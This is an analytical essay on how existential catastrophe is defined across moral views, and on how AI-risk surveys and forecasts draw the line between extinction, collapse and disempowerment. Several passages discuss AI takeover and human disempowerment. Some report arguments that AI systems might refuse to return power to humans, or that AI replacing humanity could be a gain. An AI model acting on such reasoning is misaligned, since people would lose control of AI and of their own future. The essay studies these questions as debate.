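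MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations. *Protopians*, a name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill has some sympathy with them, but thinks that the arrival of AI far more capable than humans will bring too many huge problems at once. People would need some idea of their destination to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up for medicine or slow it down for safety.

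MacAskill describes what a viatopia needs by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time. The structures also have to be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

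Most of the first group of goods, such as wealth, technology and an absence of war, make a society better at getting what it wants, but they would be just as useful to a dictator. The case for viatopia therefore rests mainly on the conditions for steering, which are also the hardest to specify. Someone has to decide which arguments are better, or at least design the process for deciding. Keeping many futures possible is also in tension with making the structures stable. A limited lock-in that protects only the ability to change course might reconcile the two, if it is feasible.

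A viatopia would be particularly hard to achieve if, as MacAskill thinks, the transition to superintelligence is already beginning. Companies and governments in a race may have no time to build institutions for reflection, and those who expect to win may not want them. A viatopia would also have to take shape while the danger was still high, whereas the long reflection would begin only after humanity had become secure.

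The definition also doesn't specify how likely a near-best future has to be for a society to count as "on track". Suppose a 60% chance is enough and near-best futures are worth between 90 and 100. A society with exactly that chance, and a future worth nothing otherwise, has an expected value between 54 and 60. A society certain to reach a future worth 70 has a higher expected value, but it isn't a viatopia because it has no chance of a near-best future. Maxipok has the same threshold problem at the lower end of the scale.

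## Whose values decide which outcome is a win

Calling a future near-best requires a view about what makes futures good. The examples so far have assigned each future a number without stating such a view. People who agree on every fact can still assign very different numbers, so the same future can count as a win under one person's values and a catastrophe under another's.

### Three futures and three moral views

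On a *total view*, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a happy life lived a million years from now counts as much as one lived today. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not made worse off. *Suffering-focused views* give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

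They disagree about these three invented futures. In the first, everyone dies painlessly this century. In the second, humanity settles other galaxies and 10^30 people live, nearly all happily, but one in a million lives in torment. In the third, humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time, or about 10^16 lives in all. Nearly all of those lives are pleasant, but again one person in a million lives in torment.

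Suppose a happy life has a value of 1, and a tormented life has a value of −100 on the total view and −10 million on a strongly suffering-focused view.

| Future | Total view | Person-affecting view | Strongly suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless early extinction | 0, the worst of the three | Bad for the 8 billion people now alive, with no further loss | 0, the best of the three |
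| Vast, mostly happy civilisation | About 10^30, the best | No better than the small society | About −9 × 10^30, the worst |
| Small, pleasant, Earth-bound society | About 10^16 | As good as the vast civilisation | About −9 × 10^16 |

On the total view, the small society has a hundred-trillionth of the vast civilisation's value, so settling for it permanently would be almost as great a loss as extinction. On the strongly suffering-focused view, the small society is better, because the vast civilisation contains 10^24 tormented lives. The vast civilisation's total value becomes negative past the point where a tormented life is as bad as about a million happy ones are good. Adding up welfare doesn't settle how many happy lives offset a tormented one, so even two people who hold the total view could disagree about whether the vast civilisation is a win.

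Greaves says it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies about extinction. On the simplest version, sudden extinction is bad because 8 billion people lose the rest of their lives, but extinction might not be bad at all if it happened because everyone freely stopped having children. This version also rates the two futures in which humanity survives as equally good if people alive today do equally well in both.

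Some people with person-affecting views add that creating a miserable life is bad, even though creating a happy one isn't good. The tormented lives then count against both surviving futures, and the happy lives of future people don't count in favour of either. On these figures, extinction again ranks best, which many people would take as a reason to revise the view.

The total view doesn't imply that extinction is bad either. Greaves mentions people who think humans do so much harm to other species that early extinction would be an improvement even by total utilitarian standards. They disagree with other total utilitarians largely about facts, such as how much animals suffer and whether people will ever treat them better.

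### When extinction can't be the benchmark

Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, which uses immediate, painless extinction as its benchmark, fails for anyone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the future has an expected value of −10 and extinction is worth 0. With a 90% threshold, the test counts every event as an existential catastrophe unless it raises expected value by at least 9. An event that leaves expected value unchanged would therefore count as a catastrophe, and so would a reform that halves the world's misery, but extinction would not.

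On a person-affecting view, the benchmark is usable but low. A war that killed nearly everyone now alive would meet it even if civilisation fully recovered within a few centuries. That recovery matters enormously on a total view, but a person-affecting view gives it little weight because the people who would benefit don't exist yet.

Greaves acknowledges this limit. She expects people who don't think premature extinction would be enormously bad to still want a concept of existential catastrophe, because they would probably count a permanent totalitarian takeover as one. They would need another benchmark, and the right one depends on why they think extinction isn't so bad.

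Her example is someone who objects to the harm humans do to animals. This person could set the benchmark by the value of human lives alone. If those lives are worth 80 and the harm to animals is −90, the future as a whole is worth −10. A takeover that made the human lives worthless and left the harm to animals unchanged would lower the total by 80. This loss equals the entire new benchmark, so the takeover correctly counts as an existential catastrophe.

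### Where suffering and existential catastrophes overlap

A *suffering catastrophe* involves suffering on an astronomical scale, and an *s-risk* is the chance of one. Michael Aird's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that only some s-risks are existential risks, correcting the common mistakes of treating the two as entirely separate and treating every s-risk as an existential risk.

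In Aird's diagram, existential catastrophes and suffering catastrophes partly overlap. A stable world dictatorship that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations is both. So is an outcome where an AI kills everyone and then runs huge numbers of simulations of suffering beings. Painless extinction would normally be only an existential catastrophe. But if vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humanity could have helped them, Aird thinks our extinction might count as a suffering catastrophe too.

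As an example of a suffering catastrophe that isn't existential, Aird quotes the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on s-risks. It imagines a universe where one quarter is filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. This could be humanity's full potential only if the happiness outweighs the suffering. If the two count equally, this universe is worth half as much as an entirely happy one. If suffering counts double, it is worth a quarter as much, and if triple, nothing. So even someone who thinks happiness can outweigh suffering might call this future an existential catastrophe if an entirely happy universe had been achievable.

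Aird accepts that the diagram depends on moral assumptions. Under a moral theory focused strongly enough on suffering, any future that didn't eliminate nearly all suffering might be an existential catastrophe, and the separate region for suffering catastrophes would disappear.

The definition of an s-risk has changed too. It used to require suffering that vastly exceeded all the suffering on Earth so far. Lukas Gloor, who used to work at the centre, explained in a comment that this definition covered a galaxy-wide utopia in which people occasionally had headaches. Readers found the label off-putting because it seemed to imply that somebody should prevent the whole utopia. The centre now requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering.

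The vast civilisation in the table is an s-risk on the older definition, but it might not be on the newer one if people already expected something much worse. People with suffering-focused views can also use the newer definition's benchmark, which doesn't depend on extinction being bad.

### Replacement by successors

People who share the total view can still disagree about who could take humanity's place. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, while Greaves requires intelligence and sentience. Aird doesn't count being replaced by our descendants as extinction if we would be happy with it. These standards can conflict. Machines we built that reasoned about right and wrong but felt nothing might meet Ord's standard but not Greaves's, and people today might dislike the idea of successors who would have wonderful lives.

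If the successors do matter morally, the total view has the uncomfortable implication that a takeover that killed everyone could be an enormous gain. If AI systems killed everyone and then created twice as many happy lives as humanity would have, the 8 billion deaths would hardly affect the sum. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists several grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, including that our replacements might be "wiser and more numerous than us".

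Someone with a total view could accept this result. They could also say that killing everyone would be wrong even if the outcome were better, but that is a judgement about the act and doesn't change how the outcomes rank. On a person-affecting view, the verdict depends almost entirely on how the replacement happens. A massacre would be terrible, but a change over many generations in which nobody died early might harm no one.

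On most views, it would be a disaster if machines without experience replaced people, but people might bring this about deliberately. Aird quotes Ord's examples of *desired dystopias*, bad futures that many of the people involved want. In one, people replace themselves with "machines incapable of feeling" without realising how much less valuable the machines are. This existential catastrophe might not be a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense, because it need not cause economic damage or a sudden rise in deaths.

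People with a total view may also disagree about what welfare is. If it consists of pleasure, machines without feelings have none, but if it consists of getting what you want, machines with goals might have a great deal. Even people who agree that feelings are essential may disagree about whether a particular machine has them. Suppose a human future is worth 60, and a machine future is worth 100 if the machines have feelings and 0 if they don't. Replacing humans with machines then has the higher expected value only if the machines are more than 60% likely to have feelings.

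Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* says we have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve which kinds of moral concern. That is a good reason not to do anything irreversible based on an estimate of the moral concern a system deserves.

### Comfortable but permanent disempowerment

People might also survive in comfort while AI systems make every important decision, forever. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that "disempowerment" could mean:

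- *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power.
- *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a flourishing life.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

In the comfortable future, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether they are also dominated depends partly on whether domination requires the AI systems to control people illegitimately or only to be able to. Bales mostly sets aside how bad each of these would be.

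Humanity can avoid full disenfranchisement in this sense without democracy. If a single human dictator ruled the world, a human would still be shaping civilisation. But nearly everyone might have a worse life than under benevolent AI systems, and no more say in how civilisation develops.

Carlsmith argues that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but notes several doubts. One is that all sufficiently intelligent systems might end up with similar goals, in which case AI systems would create much the same future as wise humans would. Carlsmith thinks the idea that some goals are intrinsically right is a bad reason to expect this. A program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after it learned what people mean by "right".

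Carlsmith finds other arguments for convergence harder to assess, such as the idea that intelligent agents have reasons to cooperate. But the history of atrocities by intelligent, strategic humans is not comforting, and AI systems much more powerful than people may gain little from being nice to them. The future could also turn out fairly well if the AI systems were conscious and happy, got what they wanted, or shared some human values.

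Carlsmith nevertheless gave a 95% probability that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while admitting to not having thought about it very much. This value judgement is the last of six premises in an argument about the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070. Multiplying the probabilities of the first five gives about 5.4%, and the sixth reduces this to about 5.1%. Someone only 50% confident in the sixth would get 2.7%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but halving the probability of the sixth premise would still halve the estimate.

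The word "unintentional" matters because Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems might be the right path, as long as people choose it knowing what they are doing. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems, and he thinks the systems may have a just claim to political rights.

This could mean that choosing our own future is valuable in itself, or that people who choose carefully are more likely to end up with a good one. Carlsmith emphasizes having time to understand the options, which suggests he mainly means the second. If so, a future could be excellent even if it were imposed. Desired dystopias show that deliberate choice does not guarantee a good outcome.

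Humans may permanently lose power even without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could replace human labour and thinking step by step, weakening people's influence over the economy, culture and nation-states. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper seems to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to AI that shared our goals could be a grave mistake.

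Some of this disagreement disappears if people can take their power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it, so delegation that people can reverse doesn't qualify. The remaining dispute is about AI systems that would refuse to return power because they judged, perhaps correctly, that people would use it badly. Someone who cares only about total welfare could see that refusal as part of a win, while someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good future would see it as a catastrophe however pleasant life becomes.

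### The charge that the definitions favour one moral view

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field's main definitions come from what Cremer and Kemp call the *techno-utopian approach*. They identify three assumptions behind it. *Transhumanism* is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human biology. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare. *Strong longtermism*, as they describe it, is the view that we may in some situations have to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future.

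Cremer and Kemp's best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, because in both cases humanity never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat the two outcomes as morally equivalent.

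Cremer and Kemp also think the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were male. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopularity doesn't make a view wrong, but they worry that researchers in a few elite universities, funded by very rich donors, are influencing decisions that affect everyone.

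Defenders can reply that two outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad. On the total view in the table, a billion years of pleasant life on Earth is better than extinction by about 10^16 happy lives. That is fair, but the complaint remains, because on the same figures both outcomes lose more than 99.99% of what was possible. People who value equality or virtue more than the number of happy lives may not think the Earth-bound society has lost anything important.

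A better reply is that the definition based on expected value doesn't specify what is valuable. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about justice could apply her test and conclude that the Earth-bound society is a success.

Cremer and Kemp argue that abstract definitions hide values instead of removing them, because researchers supply their own assumptions when they apply the definitions. They point out that *The Precipice* illustrates humanity's potential with a vision of space expansion and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, without explaining why people couldn't live well that way. They prefer Bostrom's definition in this respect because readers can see which values they would have to reject.

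This criticism applies more strongly to how people use the definitions than to the definitions themselves, with one exception. All the main definitions measure losses over humanity's whole future, so they are of little use to anyone who cares mostly about the next few generations, however that person defines "value".

Cremer and Kemp also find a circularity in Ord's plan to reach existential security before the Long Reflection, because we can't identify threats to our potential without knowing what that potential is. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures, whichever of them is best. But they think people would agree on few threats beyond such cases. For example, a transhumanist would see slowing technological progress as a threat, while somebody else would see it as a safety measure.

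Extinction can still be wrong under moral theories that give little weight to the number of future people. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Others value humanity's survival for its own sake without wanting as many future people as possible. For them, the small Earth-bound society could be a complete win.

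### Separating extinction from the ethics of societies

Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field into four subjects. *Extinction ethics* would study how good or bad human extinction would be, and *existential ethics* would study how good or bad different forms of society would be. The other two would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more likely, mostly by scientific methods. In the version they circulated in 2021, existential ethics explicitly includes comparing possible futures and how they relate to human potential. They suggest starting with the easier task of listing dystopias that most moral theories reject.

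The split would help clear up a confusion among journalists, who repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although the estimate also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. The split would also let two people agree on the probability of extinction without first agreeing on whether the Earth-bound society is a success.

But a desired dystopia would be easy to neglect under this arrangement. It kills nobody, so it doesn't belong under extinction risk, and perhaps nobody living in it would recognise it as a catastrophe. Existential ethics could explain why it would be bad, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp do expect the subjects to overlap. For example, they say that judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some debate about existential ethics.

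### Whether a descriptive definition would help

Another remedy is to define existential catastrophe without using words such as "value", "good" or "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that such a *purely descriptive* definition might make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage value judgements, and that people with different values could use the definition in the same way.

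Greaves isn't convinced. She thinks scientists can study particular events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, in descriptive terms while using an evaluative general concept to explain why those events are worth studying. On the second point, she thinks a descriptive definition only changes what people disagree about. Someone with a total view and someone who values a simple life on Earth could agree that permanent stagnation is an "existential catastrophe" but disagree about whether it is bad. With an evaluative definition, they would agree that existential catastrophes are bad but disagree about whether stagnation is one. She doesn't think either disagreement is clearly more useful to have than the other.

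She sees more merit in adding descriptive conditions, such as permanence, to an evaluative definition. But whoever chooses the conditions relies on their own beliefs about values and facts, so the new definition may leave out cases that someone with different beliefs cares about.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a more descriptive approach. It measures a future by biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency, so assessors can estimate a separate probability of permanently losing each.

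Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of irreversible collapse with survivors, and a 10% chance of comfortable but permanent disempowerment. These figures are invented, and the three outcomes don't overlap. Using this forecast, someone who counts all three as catastrophes would put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, while someone who thinks comfortable disempowerment would be fine would put it at 5%.

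The categories still contain value judgements about how much civilisational capacity is "sufficient" and which kinds of agency are "meaningful". The paper acknowledges that classifying disempowerment as existential involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. It also says that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to revise the classification.

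The three measures also leave out suffering. The vast civilisation does well on all three if its people are human and govern themselves, despite its 10^24 tormented lives. The small Earth-bound society does well on them too. Someone with a total view would want to add a measure of how many good lives a future contains, and someone with a suffering-focused view would want to count the terrible ones.

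## How surveys and forecasting questions draw the line

Most forecasts don't give separate probabilities for extinction, collapse and disempowerment. The best-known survey question about AI, for example, asks for a single probability that covers more than one of them.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The analysis covers 1,580 of the nearly 20,000 people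 invited. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses figures showing that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

This wording counts death and permanent, severe loss of control. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether living comfortably under AI rule is severe enough. A permanent human dictatorship probably doesn't count, because humans would still be in charge, and neither does a free society that wastes most of its potential. The question has no time limit.

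*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, including the addition of the word "unimpeded".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' latest median, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models presumably learned from text that discusses these surveys, so their answers are weak evidence that 10% is right.

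In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees a similar question: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The attendees already took these risks seriously, and one critic guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

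The attendees' comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were around. A third made an exception for a successor species that people had deliberately empowered and that kept many of our values. Two attendees could therefore expect the same future under AI rule and report very different risks.

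The summit's question, like AI Impacts', also fails to account for human dictators. When asked separately where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Their answers about extinction and disempowerment may therefore leave out the danger they most wanted the field to work on.

### One person's beliefs under several definitions

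In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes. He called them best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The figures for deaths and for an irreversibly worsened future cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| What counts as the bad outcome | Christiano's probability |
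|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Most people die, from a takeover or anything else | 20% |
| AI takes over, including AI that other AI systems built later | 22% |
| AI takes over, or most people die for some other reason | 31% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future in any way | 46% |

The 31% is the sum of Christiano's 22% for takeover and 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war. The last row adds 15% for everything else, including permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. Christiano's beliefs are the same in every row, but the risk is more than four times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. The chance of avoiding the bad outcome falls from 89% to 54%, and the 54% includes mediocre futures that would not count as wins.

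The bottom row is the closest to existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it, because it depends on an irreversible loss rather than deaths. It still requires a judgement about value, because Christiano counts every takeover as messing up the future, although he says one may not be objectively terrible. In about half of his takeover cases (11 percentage points), most people don't die in the ten years he considers. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but thought those cases would turn out well would put the total at 35% instead of 46%.

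None of these figures is the chance of literal extinction, since humanity can survive the deaths of most people. Commenting on the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of 9% for extinction following a takeover in the next ten years, though the extinction itself could happen up to 300 years after the takeover.

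Lists of expert opinions often omit these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Christiano's 46% in a list of estimates of extinction risk, although it warns that people define "doom" differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a Wikipedia list that puts Christiano's probability of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI at 50%. The closest figure in his own table is 11%, for most people dying, not everyone.

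Christiano seems to have become more worried since then. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This risk is closest to the takeover rows, but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 50%.

### Survival as the only alternative to catastrophe

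Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
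- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the chances that each one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of working gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%.

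The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, less than a threefold difference.

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving us would need to be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%. This is a fair challenge to confident optimists, but the 5% figure depends on the list of ways to survive being complete. Adding a fifth way with an even chance of working would halve the 6.25% to about 3%.

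Cappelen and colleagues define "survival" more broadly than avoiding extinction. Under their definition, humanity also fails to survive if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. But humanity does survive if AI systems hold political power and leave people a good deal of freedom in private. Some of the summit's attendees would have called that outcome permanent disempowerment.

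Survival stories cover whether humanity survives, but not how good its future is. One such story, the cultural plateau, might require banning machine learning, or even all artificial computation, for thousands of years. If the ban never ended, the result could be what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

| What happens | Probability | If only survival matters | If a plateau means permanent stagnation |
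|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | Success | Catastrophe |
| Cultural plateau | 25% | Success | Catastrophe |
| Alignment works | 12.5% | Success | Success |
| Oversight works | 6.25% | Success | Success |
| Everything fails | 6.25% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | | **6.25%** | **81.25%** |

The 81.25% figure is an extreme case, because a ban could end after a few thousand years and a civilisation without powerful AI might still settle space. But most of the chance of survival in this example comes from AI never becoming powerful, and people disagree about whether that would be a success.

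### Extinction forecasts and Ord's estimate

Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century is much higher than most forecasts of extinction alone. In 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction this century at about 4%. In an earlier survey, *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 1%.

Ord's figure may be 13 to 16 percentage points higher because it includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, or because he thinks extinction is more likely than the forecasters do. Only separate estimates from the same person, like Christiano's, can show how much of a gap comes from the definition.

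People also disagree widely when the definition is fixed. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven people answered exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

A question strictly about extinction should get a lower estimate than one that also covers collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further way to kill the survivors. It also distinguishes avoiding extinction for a fixed period from avoiding it altogether. A 99% chance of reaching 2100 would therefore be little evidence of existential security.

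Some forecasts use events that are easier to check. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This threshold includes disasters from which civilisation could recover, but leaves out a permanent takeover that kills nobody.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would bring the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to at least four. The question covers a political harm that death tolls miss, but it doesn't measure lock-in, because a regime that exists in 2040 could fall in 2050.

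### Questions that define a good outcome

Questions that describe the good outcome seem to be much rarer. AI Impacts has one, which Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) reproduces. Researchers answering it assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then divide 100% among five long-run impacts on humanity, which range from "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

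In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Answers also depended somewhat on how the bad outcome was worded. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the survey's finding that 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Between 41% and 51% gave extinction or severe disempowerment that same chance, depending on the exact question.

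"Rapid growth in human flourishing", the example of an extremely good outcome, is an easier standard to meet than a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia would presumably qualify as extremely good. The example also doesn't require the growth to be secure.

Yudkowsky set a much higher standard on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, they bet on what the reason for such an outcome would be. An outcome counts as okay only if it achieves "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and people alive now don't die or suffer some other awful fate. The maximum is what humanity could get from superintelligent AI that did what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer.

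This definition takes into account both lost value and deaths. A future worth 15% of the maximum isn't okay, although it could be an OK outcome in Bostrom's sense if a catastrophe requires losing more than 90% of the value. A future worth 100% isn't okay either if everyone now alive has to die for it. Yudkowsky made an exception for one answer, in which civilisation crashes before building powerful AI and a wiser one replaces it. That outcome counts as okay even if many people alive today die.

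When a reader asked why he had chosen 20%, Yudkowsky replied that the figure was "arbitrary and personal". The threshold is extremely demanding if value grows in proportion to resources. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, an okay outcome would need at least as much value as ideal use of 4 billion of them would produce. A wonderful human civilisation spread over 1,000 galaxies would achieve 0.000005% of the maximum, so it would not count as okay.

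Another reader thought it misleading to warn that AI will probably end badly for humans if "badly" includes hundreds of galaxies full of people. Someone else defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that 20% and 0.00002% feel alike to us only because both amounts are unimaginably large, though one is a million times the other. The threshold makes sense for someone who wants to know how much of the possible value we will get, but it would mislead people who mainly want to know whether they and their children will be all right.

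Traders in the market predict the reason for an okay outcome if one happens, not how likely one is. In a companion market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, traders give a 52% chance that slowing down AI development will be part of the reason and a 49% chance that a huge effort on alignment will be. Someone who thinks an okay outcome is 90% likely and someone who thinks it is 1% likely could agree on both figures.

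One likely reason such questions are scarce is that forecasters can define extinction without agreeing on what makes a future good. Somebody would have to know the maximum attainable value to decide whether humanity had achieved 20% of it.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

Several prominent estimates are 10%, but this doesn't show agreement, because they cover different outcomes and time periods. AI Impacts' latest median is 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment at any time. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the same number from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. It also reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" in the next five years without more safeguards. In that survey, $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

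Averaging different estimates is no better. The mean of Ord's one in six, Metaculus's 4% and the superforecasters' 1% is about 7%, but that isn't the probability of any single event. Adding another extinction forecast to the list would also change the mean, even if nobody had learned anything about the future.

Even estimates of the same event can be hard to combine, because they may use different time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

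We would need to know what Hubinger expects after the first decade to compare his figure with a forecast for 2100. A 10% risk per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, but he might think that nearly all the danger comes early. Williams's 70% assumes neither regulation nor a slowdown, so his overall risk depends on how likely those are. If the chance of neither were 50%, that case would contribute 35 percentage points, and he would still have to add the risk that remained with regulation or a slowdown.

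Comparisons are more informative when the question stays the same. AI Impacts' median rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that researchers became more worried, although each survey reached a different sample.
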